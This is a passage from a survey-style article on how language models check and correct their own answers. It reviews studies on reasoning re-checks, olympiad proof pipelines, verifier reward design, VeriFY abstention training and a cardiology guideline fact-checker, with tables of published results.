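On average, separate questions raised recall from 55% to 59% without lowering acceptance of right answers, which still left a false acceptance rate of 41%. The method helped most with the two smaller Qwen models, which had accepted almost everything on rereading. But recall fell for three of the eight models, including both GPT-OSS models, which were the best at flagging their own errors.

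Using these checks to choose which answers to revise changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +3.9 points for the six Llama and Qwen models, but raised it by 15.9 points for GPT-OSS 20B and 22.2 for GPT-OSS 120B. On AIME competition problems, GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy rose from 28% to 83%. But its first answers averaged about 500 tokens, while its checks used about 10,000 tokens per problem, and the new attempts could draw on the reasoning in those checks. Much of the gain may therefore come from working on the problem for longer. The model reached 78% by criticizing its answer and rewriting it from scratch, so going back to a particular step added little for this model.

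### Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason

A model can correctly reject a wrong answer but fault a step that is correct. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, counted how often this happens. GPT-4o-mini answered 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 200 AIME problems, then accepted or rejected each of its answers and gave reasons. GPT-5-mini judged whether a rejection identified the actual error. In a second version, GPT-4o-mini was told to accept an answer only if every part of it had support. The table gives counts derived from the published results.

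| | GPQA, plain check | GPQA, strict check | AIME, plain check | AIME, strict check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 129 | 129 | 173 | 173 |
| Rejected | 75 | 88 | 117 | 131 |
| Rejected, with the actual error named | 19 | 24 | 30 | 38 |
| Right answers accepted | 43 of 69 | 39 of 69 | 21 of 27 | 19 of 27 |

With the plain check, recall on GPQA is 58% if every rejection of a wrong answer counts, but only 15% if the model must also name the error. On AIME the figures are 68% and 17%. The strict instructions raised recall by both measures on both tests, but the model also rejected a few more correct answers.

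A wrong reason for rejecting a bad answer matters more when the model has to correct that answer, because it may then revise the wrong step. If the system only withholds rejected answers, the rejection protects the user equally well whatever the reason. The exact shares may not carry over to newer systems, since GPT-4o-mini is an old model and the judge was also a model that could misread an explanation.

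Liu and colleagues suspect that models check only the most prominent claim. They tested this with statements about clinical trials, tables and charts in which the main claim was right but a less obvious part was wrong. All eight commercial models rejected these statements less often than ordinary false ones. On charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87% of the ordinary false statements but 61% of those with a less obvious error. A model that checks this way would miss a small error in a solution whose overall method looks sound.

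### Re-checks inside a model's own working

Reasoning models often stop to check a result before they finish an answer, as the keyword counts in the 37-model study suggested. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, examined what these re-checks accomplish. They split four models' solutions to competition mathematics problems into steps and had GPT-5 label them. GPT-5 first picked out the steps in which a model commented on its own reasoning. It then separated changes of strategy from re-checks of an earlier result, and divided the re-checks into two groups:

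- **Corrective:** the check exposes a wrong result and replaces it with a right one.
- **Confirmatory:** everything else, including a check that reaches the same result again.

Between 85% and 95% of re-checks were confirmatory. A human expert labelled 1,000 of the steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them. The expert labelled 54 of 482 re-checks (11%) as corrective.

The percentage of confirmatory checks can't by itself establish Long and colleagues' conclusion that models check too much. Suppose a model re-checks 100 results, 8 of which are wrong, and catches 7 of the 8. Then 93% of its checks are confirmatory even though it finds nearly every error. If 20 of the results were wrong and it still caught only 7, the percentage would be the same, but it would have missed 13 errors. Under GPT-5's instructions, checks that miss errors count as confirmatory, as do checks that introduce new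 mistakes, so the figure includes both needless checks and failed ones.

Suppressing the checks gives better evidence of how useful they are. A small classifier detected when a model was starting a re-check, and a program then inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. In a selective version, the program first looked up 30 similar re-checks from earlier solutions and inserted the sentence only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary.

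| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, all re-checks suppressed | Accuracy, selective | Length, all suppressed | Length, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% | −11.4% | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% | −11.0% | −7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% | −12.7% | −8.9% |

Suppressing every detected re-check lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, which means about 7–10% more wrong answers. This probably understates the value of the checks, because the models sometimes resumed checking anyway. Selective suppression kept accuracy roughly level, so many of the re-checks seem unnecessary. But the saving was modest, at most 16.8%. The 20.3% maximum in the paper's abstract comes from suppressing every detected re-check on one benchmark.

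### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Another way to test these checks is to plant an error and see whether the model recovers. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A second model then altered them, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division. The first model continued from the altered text as if it had written it, without being told to look for mistakes.

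In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The altered text changed the overtime multiplier to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated an overtime rate of $15 an hour, then corrected it to $12 based on the 1.2 given in the problem.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, including a version in which the altered opening came from a different model.

| Model | Undisturbed | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
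|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |

R1, a reasoning model, lost only 7 points, so its re-checks evidently can catch errors. On problems it nearly always solves, most of the results it confirms are probably correct, which would explain a low rate of correction. The smallest models usually carried the error through. QwQ, also a reasoning model, recovered much less often from another model's opening, and Silver and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar style kept it from starting its usual self-checking.

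Planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. Eliza's overtime rate was still in the question, so rereading the question was enough to expose the change. A model's own mistake may come from misunderstanding the question, and the model may misunderstand it again on a second reading.

On factual questions, models did much worse with their own mistakes. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) studied 111 answers in which a model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. None of the answers later corrected the fact, partly because of how the researchers chose them. A correction made in a model's preliminary reasoning would also not have appeared in the answers. But when the researchers asked for each fact on its own, the models got only 2 of the 111 right, so rereading would rarely have helped.

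Sadi and colleagues also replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, which suggests that an early error can lead to later ones, although correcting it was not enough to keep the rest of the answer accurate. But replacing it with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. The original error may have led to particular false elaborations, or the model may have invented fewer details the second time.

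When a problem leaves out information needed to solve it, a checker has to look for unwarranted assumptions as well as wrong arithmetic. Suppose a problem gives the price of three boxes of pencils but not the number of pencils in a box, and the model must find the price of one pencil. A model that assumes ten per box can do all the arithmetic correctly and still give an unsupported answer. ProcessBench would mark that assumption as the first wrong step, because its rules count unwarranted assumptions as errors. But ProcessBench and the planted-error tests use problems that have answers, so they don't show whether training for reasoning makes a model more likely to point out that a number is missing or to make one up.

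## Self-verification in mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that models can find and fix their own errors. In the 2023 tests, telling models to look for problems in their answers lowered their accuracy on school arithmetic. By 2025, models that repeatedly checked and revised their proofs could solve five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. These systems checked their work far more often than the earlier ones, and some of the models were specially trained to check.

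### Testing a step without recalling a fact

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) instruct a checking model to look for errors, and give as an example the false claim that if A > B and C > D, then A − C > B − D. The model can test this claim with numbers, since 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, but 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 0. The test doesn't require the model to recall another fact, whereas checking a person's birthday would. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) notes that models find their own hallucinations especially hard to diagnose.

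Some parts of a proof depend on memory. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on new competitions in *MathArena* and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited theorems that don't exist when it couldn't find a valid proof. A grading rule in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) helps with this by requiring a solution that relies on a result from a paper to prove that result too. The checker can then examine an argument instead of trying to remember a reference.

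*S²R* (2025) reports that models asked to verify an answer tend to solve the problem again and compare results. This can expose an error, but it is much like adding one more sample to a majority vote.

### Solve, check and revise

Huang and Yang's procedure uses one model throughout, with no web search, code or other tools:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions to present only what it can prove.
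2. It reviews and improves the solution.
3. Acting as a grader, it lists the faults it finds, separating critical errors from gaps in the justification.
4. In an optional step, it reviews the list and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a solution that passes five checks, and rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

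If a run fails, the program can start again from the beginning.

The five checks matter because most early solutions are wrong. Suppose 10% are right, and one check accepts 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones. Only 17% of the accepted solutions would be right. If five checks made independent errors, a right solution would pass all of them 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and a wrong one 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so 68% of the accepted solutions would be right. Requiring a solution to pass all five would reject about two in five right solutions, but the program can write more. In practice the errors are not independent, since a model may miss the same flaw every time. Huang and Yang did not measure their checker's error rates, though they observed that it seldom missed critical errors.

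The procedure solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with each of three models. Huang and Yang compare this result with those from MathArena, for which each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose one for human graders to mark.

| Model | Best of 32, points out of 42 | Check-and-revise procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 (38%) | 5 of 6 problems |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 (32%) | 5 of 6 problems |
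| Grok 4 | 5.0 (12%) | 5 of 6 problems |

(Huang and Yang give Grok 4's baseline as 21.4%, but the MathArena paper reports 5 points.)

The baseline already includes some self-verification, because the model compared its own proofs in a knockout tournament. One of the human judges estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection. The procedure's further gain must come from revision, repeated checking or additional computation. Huang and Yang say that Gemini nearly always used its whole reasoning allowance in step 1, and that step 2 in effect gives it a second one. They didn't give the baseline the same number of tokens, so the result doesn't show how much the checking contributed.

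The grading also differed. Two human judges marked each baseline proof, while Huang and Yang offer their published proofs as the main evidence for their score. They do report an independent test by MathArena, which ran their code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students. It scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone, but again the procedure presumably used far more computation.

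All three models failed on the sixth IMO problem, which was about tiles on a grid. Gemini's attempted proof assumed that every tile lay entirely on one side of the uncovered squares, but a tile can extend across both sides.

### Training a grader and an honest prover

Huang and Yang used existing models, but Shao and colleagues trained theirs to check its own proofs. Without this training, the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

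They first trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs so that it produces more of them. Mathematicians graded sample proofs 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamental flaw. The verifier wrote a critique and a grade, and earned

1 − |its grade − the expert's grade|,

provided that it followed the required format.

A verifier could still earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 but inventing the fault, much as GPT-4o-mini often rejected wrong answers for the wrong reason. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, a "meta-verifier", on expert ratings of the critiques. It judges whether the faults exist and whether they justify the grade. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grades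 less accurate. But the meta-verifier also supplied the quality scores, so some of the improvement may reflect the verifier learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than better ones.

The prover, the model that writes the proofs, must also grade its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × (1 − |its own grade − proof grade|) × quality of its self-critique.

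The verifier supplies the proof grade and the quality rating. The table shows the reward for different outcomes, assuming the self-critique gets full marks whenever the prover grades its own proof correctly.

| Proof | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct (1) | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 1 | 0.50 at most |
| Wrong (0) | 0 | 0.24 |
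| Wrong (0) | 1 | 0 |

Admitting failure earns a higher reward than falsely claiming success, but a correct proof always earns more than an admitted failure. If a proof is either completely right or completely wrong, the prover should claim success when it thinks the proof has more than a 50% chance of being right. AA-Omniscience's net score has the same confidence threshold.

For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In each later round it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight critiques, and wrote 512 revisions. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the best proof for each problem. The system solved five of six problems at IMO 2025 and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for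 American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. All three contests took place before the model was released, so its training data may have included some of the solutions.

The same model wrote and checked all the proofs in these searches, so they count as self-verification. But the model had learned proof-checking from expert grades and a separately trained verifier, and each search used a very large amount of computation. The results show that training and computation together can make self-verification work on difficult proofs, but not how much each contributed.

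### Proofs that pass every check

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a later olympiad system that gives a better idea of how reliable such checks are. The system used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from Nvidia: the general release, one trained on worked examples, and one trained by reinforcement learning. The reward for the third was much like Shao and colleagues', but without the part for honest self-assessment. Official graders gave the system's proofs 30 out of 42 at IMO 2026, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The reward for self-assessment is evidently not essential when the system checks each proof separately.

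Two of the versions each checked every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts were favourable. This is closer to checking by related models than to strict self-verification. Moshkov and colleagues tested several acceptance rules on 300 proofs, using GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 as a jury to decide which proofs were correct.

| Checker and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
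|---|---|---|
| General release, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-trained, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Example-trained, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The strict rule rejects four in five correct proofs. That is tolerable in a search, because a rejected proof stays available for revision, while accepting a wrong proof can end the search. A user with only one answer to check would find such a verifier much less useful. The sample contained many difficult proofs, so the rates would differ on ordinary ones.

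Repeated checks also made the same mistakes. A counterexample refuted the conclusion of one accepted proof, yet all three versions gave the proof full marks eight times each. Even if each check had an independent 50% chance of accepting it, all 24 would do so only about once in 17 million cases. At the olympiad, the system's own checkers and the outside jury both put the score at about 32, because they gave too much credit to proofs for two problems that the official graders gave one point each. Models from different companies evidently missed some of the same errors.

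Moshkov and colleagues also tested whether more attempts alone would help. On 30 practice problems worth 210 points, 128 first-round attempts per problem from the reinforcement-trained version gave a jury score of 135, and 256 gave 139. Adding 64 attempts from the example-trained version to the first 128 took about as much computation as adding the second 128, but raised the score to 159. A full search with the reinforcement-trained version alone, with up to seven rounds of revision, reached 180. Revision therefore seems to improve the score more than resampling does, although the full search also used more computation.

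### Gains over a majority vote

When a problem has a short final answer, self-consistency is an easy alternative to checking. In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to solve problems and judge their own recent solutions. They used stored answers to determine which solutions and verdicts were right. They gave larger rewards for harder judgements, such as spotting a wrong solution to a problem the model usually solved.

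At test time, each model wrote 16 solutions and estimated the probability that each was correct. In an ordinary vote every solution counts as 1. Here it counts as

1 + α × estimated probability of being correct,

where α controls how much the checks matter. The table compares this with an ordinary vote over 16 solutions from the same trained model.

| Test | 7B model, ordinary vote | 7B model, weighted vote | 1.5B model, ordinary vote | 1.5B model, weighted vote |
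|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 86.0% | 87.2% | 91.0% | 93.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.7% | 26.7% | 52.0% | 57.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.7% | 19.0% | 36.7% | 37.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 71.3% | 73.3% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.1% | 39.7% | 47.6% | 51.0% |

The average gain was 0.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.4 points for the smaller one, which had started from a model trained for long reasoning. However, the two methods used equal numbers of samples, not equal computation. Checking a solution took 24% as many tokens as generating one with the larger model and 35% with the smaller, so an ordinary vote with the same computation would have had about 20 solutions for the larger model and 22 for the smaller. The extra solutions would probably have closed only part of the smaller model's gap. Its 93.6% on MATH500 is also somewhat inflated, because it comes from the best of four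 values of α on the same 500 problems. With α at 1, it scored 91.0%, the same as an ordinary vote.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether learning to check solutions can also improve a model's first answer. For each of three sizes of Qwen2.5, they trained one version only to solve problems and another only to judge its own solutions, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They trained a third version by alternating between the two tasks. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests and average solution length.

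| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve. Their solutions were also shorter, so longer reasoning at test time can't explain the result. But solving-only training was not always hard to match. On MATH500 with voting, the smallest model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after learning to solve and 55.2% after learning to judge.

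Chen and colleagues also added self-verification to a vote with this smallest model. After training to judge, the checks raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on OlympiadBench, and made no difference on Minerva, another set of problems. The gain on AIME 2025, from 3.3% to 6.7%, was one problem out of 30. After training only to solve, adding the checks lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH500 and 2.2 on Minerva. Training therefore made the checks more useful, but the gains were small and the models were far weaker than today's best. (The next section covers similar training on factual questions.)

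### Formal proof checkers

A program such as Lean can check a proof without relying on a language model's judgement. The proof must be written in a formal language so that the program can test every step against fixed logical rules. Lean will reject a flawed step that a model has overlooked 24 times in a row. This is external verification, even if a model wrote the proof.

Problems and proofs used to be hard to put into formal language. Google DeepMind (2025) says that experts had to translate the IMO 2024 problems for its formal systems, which then took two to three days to solve them, while its 2025 system worked in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5 hours. By then formal systems were catching up, and Shao and colleagues note that the formal system Seed-Prover also solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean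 and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found with Claude.

Lean checks a proof only against the statement in the formal file. If a translator leaves out a condition or changes a definition, Lean may accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, so someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

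## Training a model to check its factual answers: VeriFY

Training can teach a model to detect when its recall of a fact is unreliable, even though it can't check the fact by redoing a calculation or running a proof checker. VeriFY, a method from February 2026, trains a model to generate and answer a second question about the same fact, and to withhold its original answer if the two answers conflict. In its developers' tests on eight open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, all eight gave fewer wrong answers to trivia questions after the training, mostly because they declined to answer more often.

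### Training a model to refuse

VeriFY's developers compared it with a simpler kind of training. A model answers questions whose answers are known, a program replaces each wrong answer with "I don't know", and the model trains on the result. *R-Tuning* (2023), an early method of this kind, made models more accurate on the questions they attempted.

That result doesn't show that the training taught models to choose well which questions to answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has the lower error rate among its answers, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison therefore needs both models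 to answer the same share of questions (equal coverage).

Zhang and colleagues compared models trained with R-Tuning to the same models without refusal training. For the models without refusal training, they withheld the answers with the highest semantic entropy, those whose samples disagreed most. Across three models and three sets of closed-book questions, R-Tuning had the higher average error rate among answers given, at 29.0% compared with 23.6%. When Llama-3.1-8B answered 73.9% of the questions in TriviaQA, the error rates were 12.5% with R-Tuning and 7.1% without it.

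Reinforcement learning did better. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, as AA-Omniscience's net score does. At equal coverage, its average error rate was 26.9%, against 31.3% for the untrained models. This advantage came from giving better answers, since Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL was no better at choosing what to withhold. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, and the disagreement method did equally well.

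Fixed rewards can also make a model decline to answer too often, which *KARL* (2026) calls abstention collapse. This kind of training compares several responses to the same question. When all of them are refusals, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

### One question through VeriFY

VeriFY trains a model on written traces of a check. One trace starts with the question of who was US president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared:

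1. **First answer.** The model says that Dwight Eisenhower was president in 1950, when the strip began.
2. **Probing question.** It asks which US leader held office in the year *Peanuts* first appeared.
3. **Separate answer.** It answers Harry Truman.
4. **Second attempt.** It returns to the original question, taking the probing question and its answer into account, and again says Truman.
5. **Consistency judgment.** It compares Eisenhower with Truman and finds a conflict.
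6. **Decision.** It says that it doesn't know enough to answer.

Truman is correct. The model gave that name twice but still declined to answer, because VeriFY doesn't choose between conflicting answers. It uses self-verification to decide when to abstain, rather than to correct the answer. Like other agreement checks, it would have accepted Eisenhower if the model had given that name every time.

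After training, the model writes the whole trace itself. For the training examples, however, a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the probing questions and compared the answers, with access to the correct answer. The model being trained supplied all the answers, because the traces had to reflect its own knowledge. It answered each probing question without seeing its first answer, as in factored Chain-of-Verification. But when it writes a trace for a user, its first answer is already in its context and may influence the later ones.

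### Leaving false answers out of the loss

Ordinary fine-tuning makes every word of an example response more probable. Training on the *Peanuts* trace would therefore teach the model to decline, but also to write that Eisenhower was president in 1950. VeriFY avoids this by changing the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −sum of m × log(probability of each word, given the words before it).

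The value of m is 0 for the words of a false answer and 1 for the rest of the response, so training doesn't reward the model for producing the false answer. The false answer remains in the context when the model predicts the later stages, so the model can learn to notice the conflict without learning to repeat the error. *Small Language Model Can Self-correct* (2024) had already masked wrong first answers this way, in examples where the model then corrected itself.

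Earlier experiments suggest that the risk is real. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), models hallucinated more as fine-tuning taught them new facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes much of this to interference between related facts. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, a model made errors about real cities such as Milan. When a meaningless code replaced the invented city's name, the training had no such effect.

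Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, removed claims from training responses if a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model couldn't recall them consistently. The share of supported claims in the biographies the model wrote rose from 36% to 56%. But it refused to write 252 of 500 biographies, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell by half.

These studies concern facts that were new to the model. The false answers in a VeriFY trace are the model's own, so repeating them might do less damage. VeriFY therefore tests this more directly by also training each model without masking.

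### How VeriFY counts a needless refusal

The developers count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. They call a refusal unnecessary if the original model had answered that question correctly. Their main measures are

precision = correct / (correct + wrong)

recall = correct / (correct + unnecessary refusals).

Precision is one minus the error rate among answers. Recall here is relative to what the original model knew, so a model can have high recall even if it knows little. F1 combines precision and recall using the same formula as in the Chain-of-Verification tests.

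The estimate of unnecessary refusals counts a lucky guess as knowledge, so a model's recall falls when it sensibly declines a question it once guessed right. The estimate also does not capture cases where the first answer was wrong but the model knew the right one. The *Peanuts* refusal, for example, would count as appropriate because the original answer was Eisenhower, even though the model later produced the right name. If training turns a right answer into a wrong one, the question is excluded from recall and affects only precision.

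### TriviaQA: a small lead over self-consistency

The table shows results for two models on TriviaQA. Both versions of VeriFY use the same traces, but the second masks false answers with a variant called minimal masking. For self-consistency, the untrained model gives one answer and then samples several more. It keeps the first answer if at least half of the others agree with it and otherwise declines to answer. All figures are percentages, and the last five for self-consistency with Gemma follow from its correct and wrong answers.

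| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Refused, unnecessary | Refused, other | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 77.0 | 22.0 | – | – | 77.8 | – | – |
| Trained to refuse | 64.3 | 6.9 | 14.0 | 14.7 | 90.3 | 82.1 | 86.0 |
| Self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 3.0 | 11.7 | 86.8 | 96.1 | 91.2 |
| Unmasked VeriFY | 70.5 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 14.4 | 91.5 | 89.2 | 90.3 |
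| Masked VeriFY | 74.3 | 9.7 | 5.1 | 10.9 | 88.4 | 93.5 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 79.9 | 14.8 | – | – | 84.4 | – | – |
| Trained to refuse | 70.2 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 11.5 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 88.5 |
| Self-consistency | 58.4 | 2.1 | 21.5 | 18.0 | 96.6 | 73.1 | 83.2 |
| Unmasked VeriFY | 73.8 | 10.4 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 87.6 | 91.7 | 89.6 |
| Masked VeriFY | 75.0 | 10.1 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 88.2 | 92.5 | 90.3 |

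With Gemma, masked VeriFY avoided 12.3 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost 2.7 correct ones. That is a good trade-off, but self-consistency did nearly as well without any training. Compared with self-consistency, VeriFY gave only 0.3 more correct answers and 1.6 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, and its F1 was slightly lower. VeriFY's practical advantage is that the model writes one longer response instead of several separate ones.

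VeriFY also needlessly refused more questions than self-consistency did, but it made up for this by answering some questions the original model had missed. Its correct answers and unnecessary refusals add up to 79.4%, so at least 2.4% of all questions must be new successes. Some of these may come from practice on TriviaQA questions rather than from checking, since the model trained to refuse had at least 1.3% new successes by the same calculation.

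The Llama results are harder to rank. VeriFY avoided 4.7 wrong answers per hundred but lost 4.9 correct ones. This is better than discarding answers at random, which would mostly remove correct ones, but it's worthwhile only if a wrong answer is worse than a missing correct one. Self-consistency gave 8.0 fewer wrong answers than VeriFY but also 16.6 fewer correct ones, so it would be the better choice if a wrong answer is more than about twice as bad as a missing correct one.

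Self-consistency might also have done better with a different setup. The developers found that the smaller Llama and Qwen models were unreliable at judging whether two answers agreed, and they suggest that a stronger judge may be necessary. They also used a single cutoff for agreement. With Llama, self-consistency answered 61% of the questions and VeriFY answered 85%. Testing a range of cutoffs would have let them compare the two methods at equal coverage.

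The evidence for masking is mixed. With Gemma, it reduced unnecessary refusals from 8.5% to 5.1%, but wrong answers rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. Wrong answers were also higher with minimal masking than without it for four of the other seven models. The drop in refusals fits the developers' explanation, because a model that had learned to write false first answers and then reject them would refuse questions it could have answered. Masking mainly made the models more willing to answer, and it did not consistently reduce the number of wrong answers that reached the user.

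The TriviaQA results do not match VeriFY's headline claim of a 9.7–53.3% reduction in hallucination. With minimal masking, the share of questions answered wrongly fell by 4.7 to 28.7 percentage points across the eight models, a relative reduction of 32% to 70%. Llama-3.1-8B had the smallest reduction on both measures. The share answered correctly fell by 1.2 to 6.2 points, close to the 0.4–5.7% loss of recall in the headline claim.

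### Other questions and larger models

The developers also tested the TriviaQA-trained models on HotpotQA, on NQ-Open, which consists of real Google queries, and on FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. They supplied no passages, so even HotpotQA tested the models' memory. The table shows the percentages of questions that Gemma-2-9B with masked VeriFY answered correctly and incorrectly. The self-consistency figures are calculated from that method's published precision and recall.

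| Test | Original, correct / wrong | Trained to refuse, correct / wrong | Self-consistency, correct / wrong | VeriFY, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.0 / 46.7 | 15.7 / 8.5 | 29.3 / 23.1 | 30.2 / 23.7 |
| NQ-Open | 49.7 / 43.2 | 30.1 / 12.6 | 42.1 / 25.5 | 43.7 / 24.3 |
| FreshQA | 44.0 / 44.0 | 26.2 / 12.8 | 40.0 / 33.0 | 38.4 / 27.6 |

The checking carried over to new questions. VeriFY kept far more correct answers than training to refuse, which lost more than half of them on HotpotQA. But VeriFY and self-consistency again had similar results, and 36% to 44% of the answers VeriFY let through were wrong.

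VeriFY transferred less well to Llama-3.1-8B. On HotpotQA, the share of questions the model answered fell from 64.7% to 60.6%, while its precision rose only from 49.9% to 50.2%, so the check was barely better than discarding answers at random. Precision rose more on FreshQA, from 45.5% to 49.2%.

Models did not learn when to decline from traces made for another model family. Qwen2.5-7B declined 29.3% of TriviaQA questions after training on its own traces, 24.7% after training on traces from the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, and 0.3% after training on traces from Gemma-2-9B. Within a family, traces transferred less well from a larger model to a smaller one. Gemma-2-2B declined 28.1% of questions after training on its own traces, but only 4.3% after training on traces from Gemma-2-9B.

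The baselines did not include a model without VeriFY training that was prompted to follow the same six stages, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of training from the benefit of asking a second question. All four tests used short factual questions, where one comparison is enough to decide whether to answer. A biography would need a separate check for each claim and a way to drop some claims while keeping others.

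There is little evidence about larger models. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter Arabic and English model trained partly on traces like these. The model scored 59.5 on a set of hallucination tests where higher is better, compared with 58.3 for Gemma-3-27B, which Google built from the same base model. Abbas and colleagues also trained their model on about 120 billion extra tokens and taught it to refuse questions it had got wrong, so the 1.2-point difference can't be attributed to self-verification.

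## Checking medical answers against guidelines: an audit of the checker

Checking an answer against a document can catch an error that the model repeats every time, which VeriFY can't do. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer questions about heart disease and a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, check the answers against European Society of Cardiology guidelines. This is external verification rather than self-verification, but it is relevant here because people examined every claim that the checker rejected on its first pass, whereas most evaluations of such systems count each rejected claim as an error and each accepted claim as correct.

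### Five stages and four ways of searching

The study used 160 questions. Of these, 100 require applying a guideline to a patient from a published case report, and the other 60 ask for facts such as thresholds. Half of all the questions concern a 2025 guideline on heart valves, and the rest concern guidelines from 2021 to 2024. Recent guidelines are a hard test because a model may answer from an older edition.

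Each answer goes through five stages:

1. GPT-5.4 answers from memory in six or seven sentences, under instructions to be specific and not to hedge.
2. GPT-4.1-mini splits the answer into single claims and marks each one as a general guideline fact or a statement about the patient.
3. For each guideline fact, a program retrieves the five most similar passages from the guidelines.
4. GPT-4.1-mini labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. Statements about the patient automatically count as unverifiable.
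5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims, and the new answer goes back to stage 2, for up to three rounds of correction.

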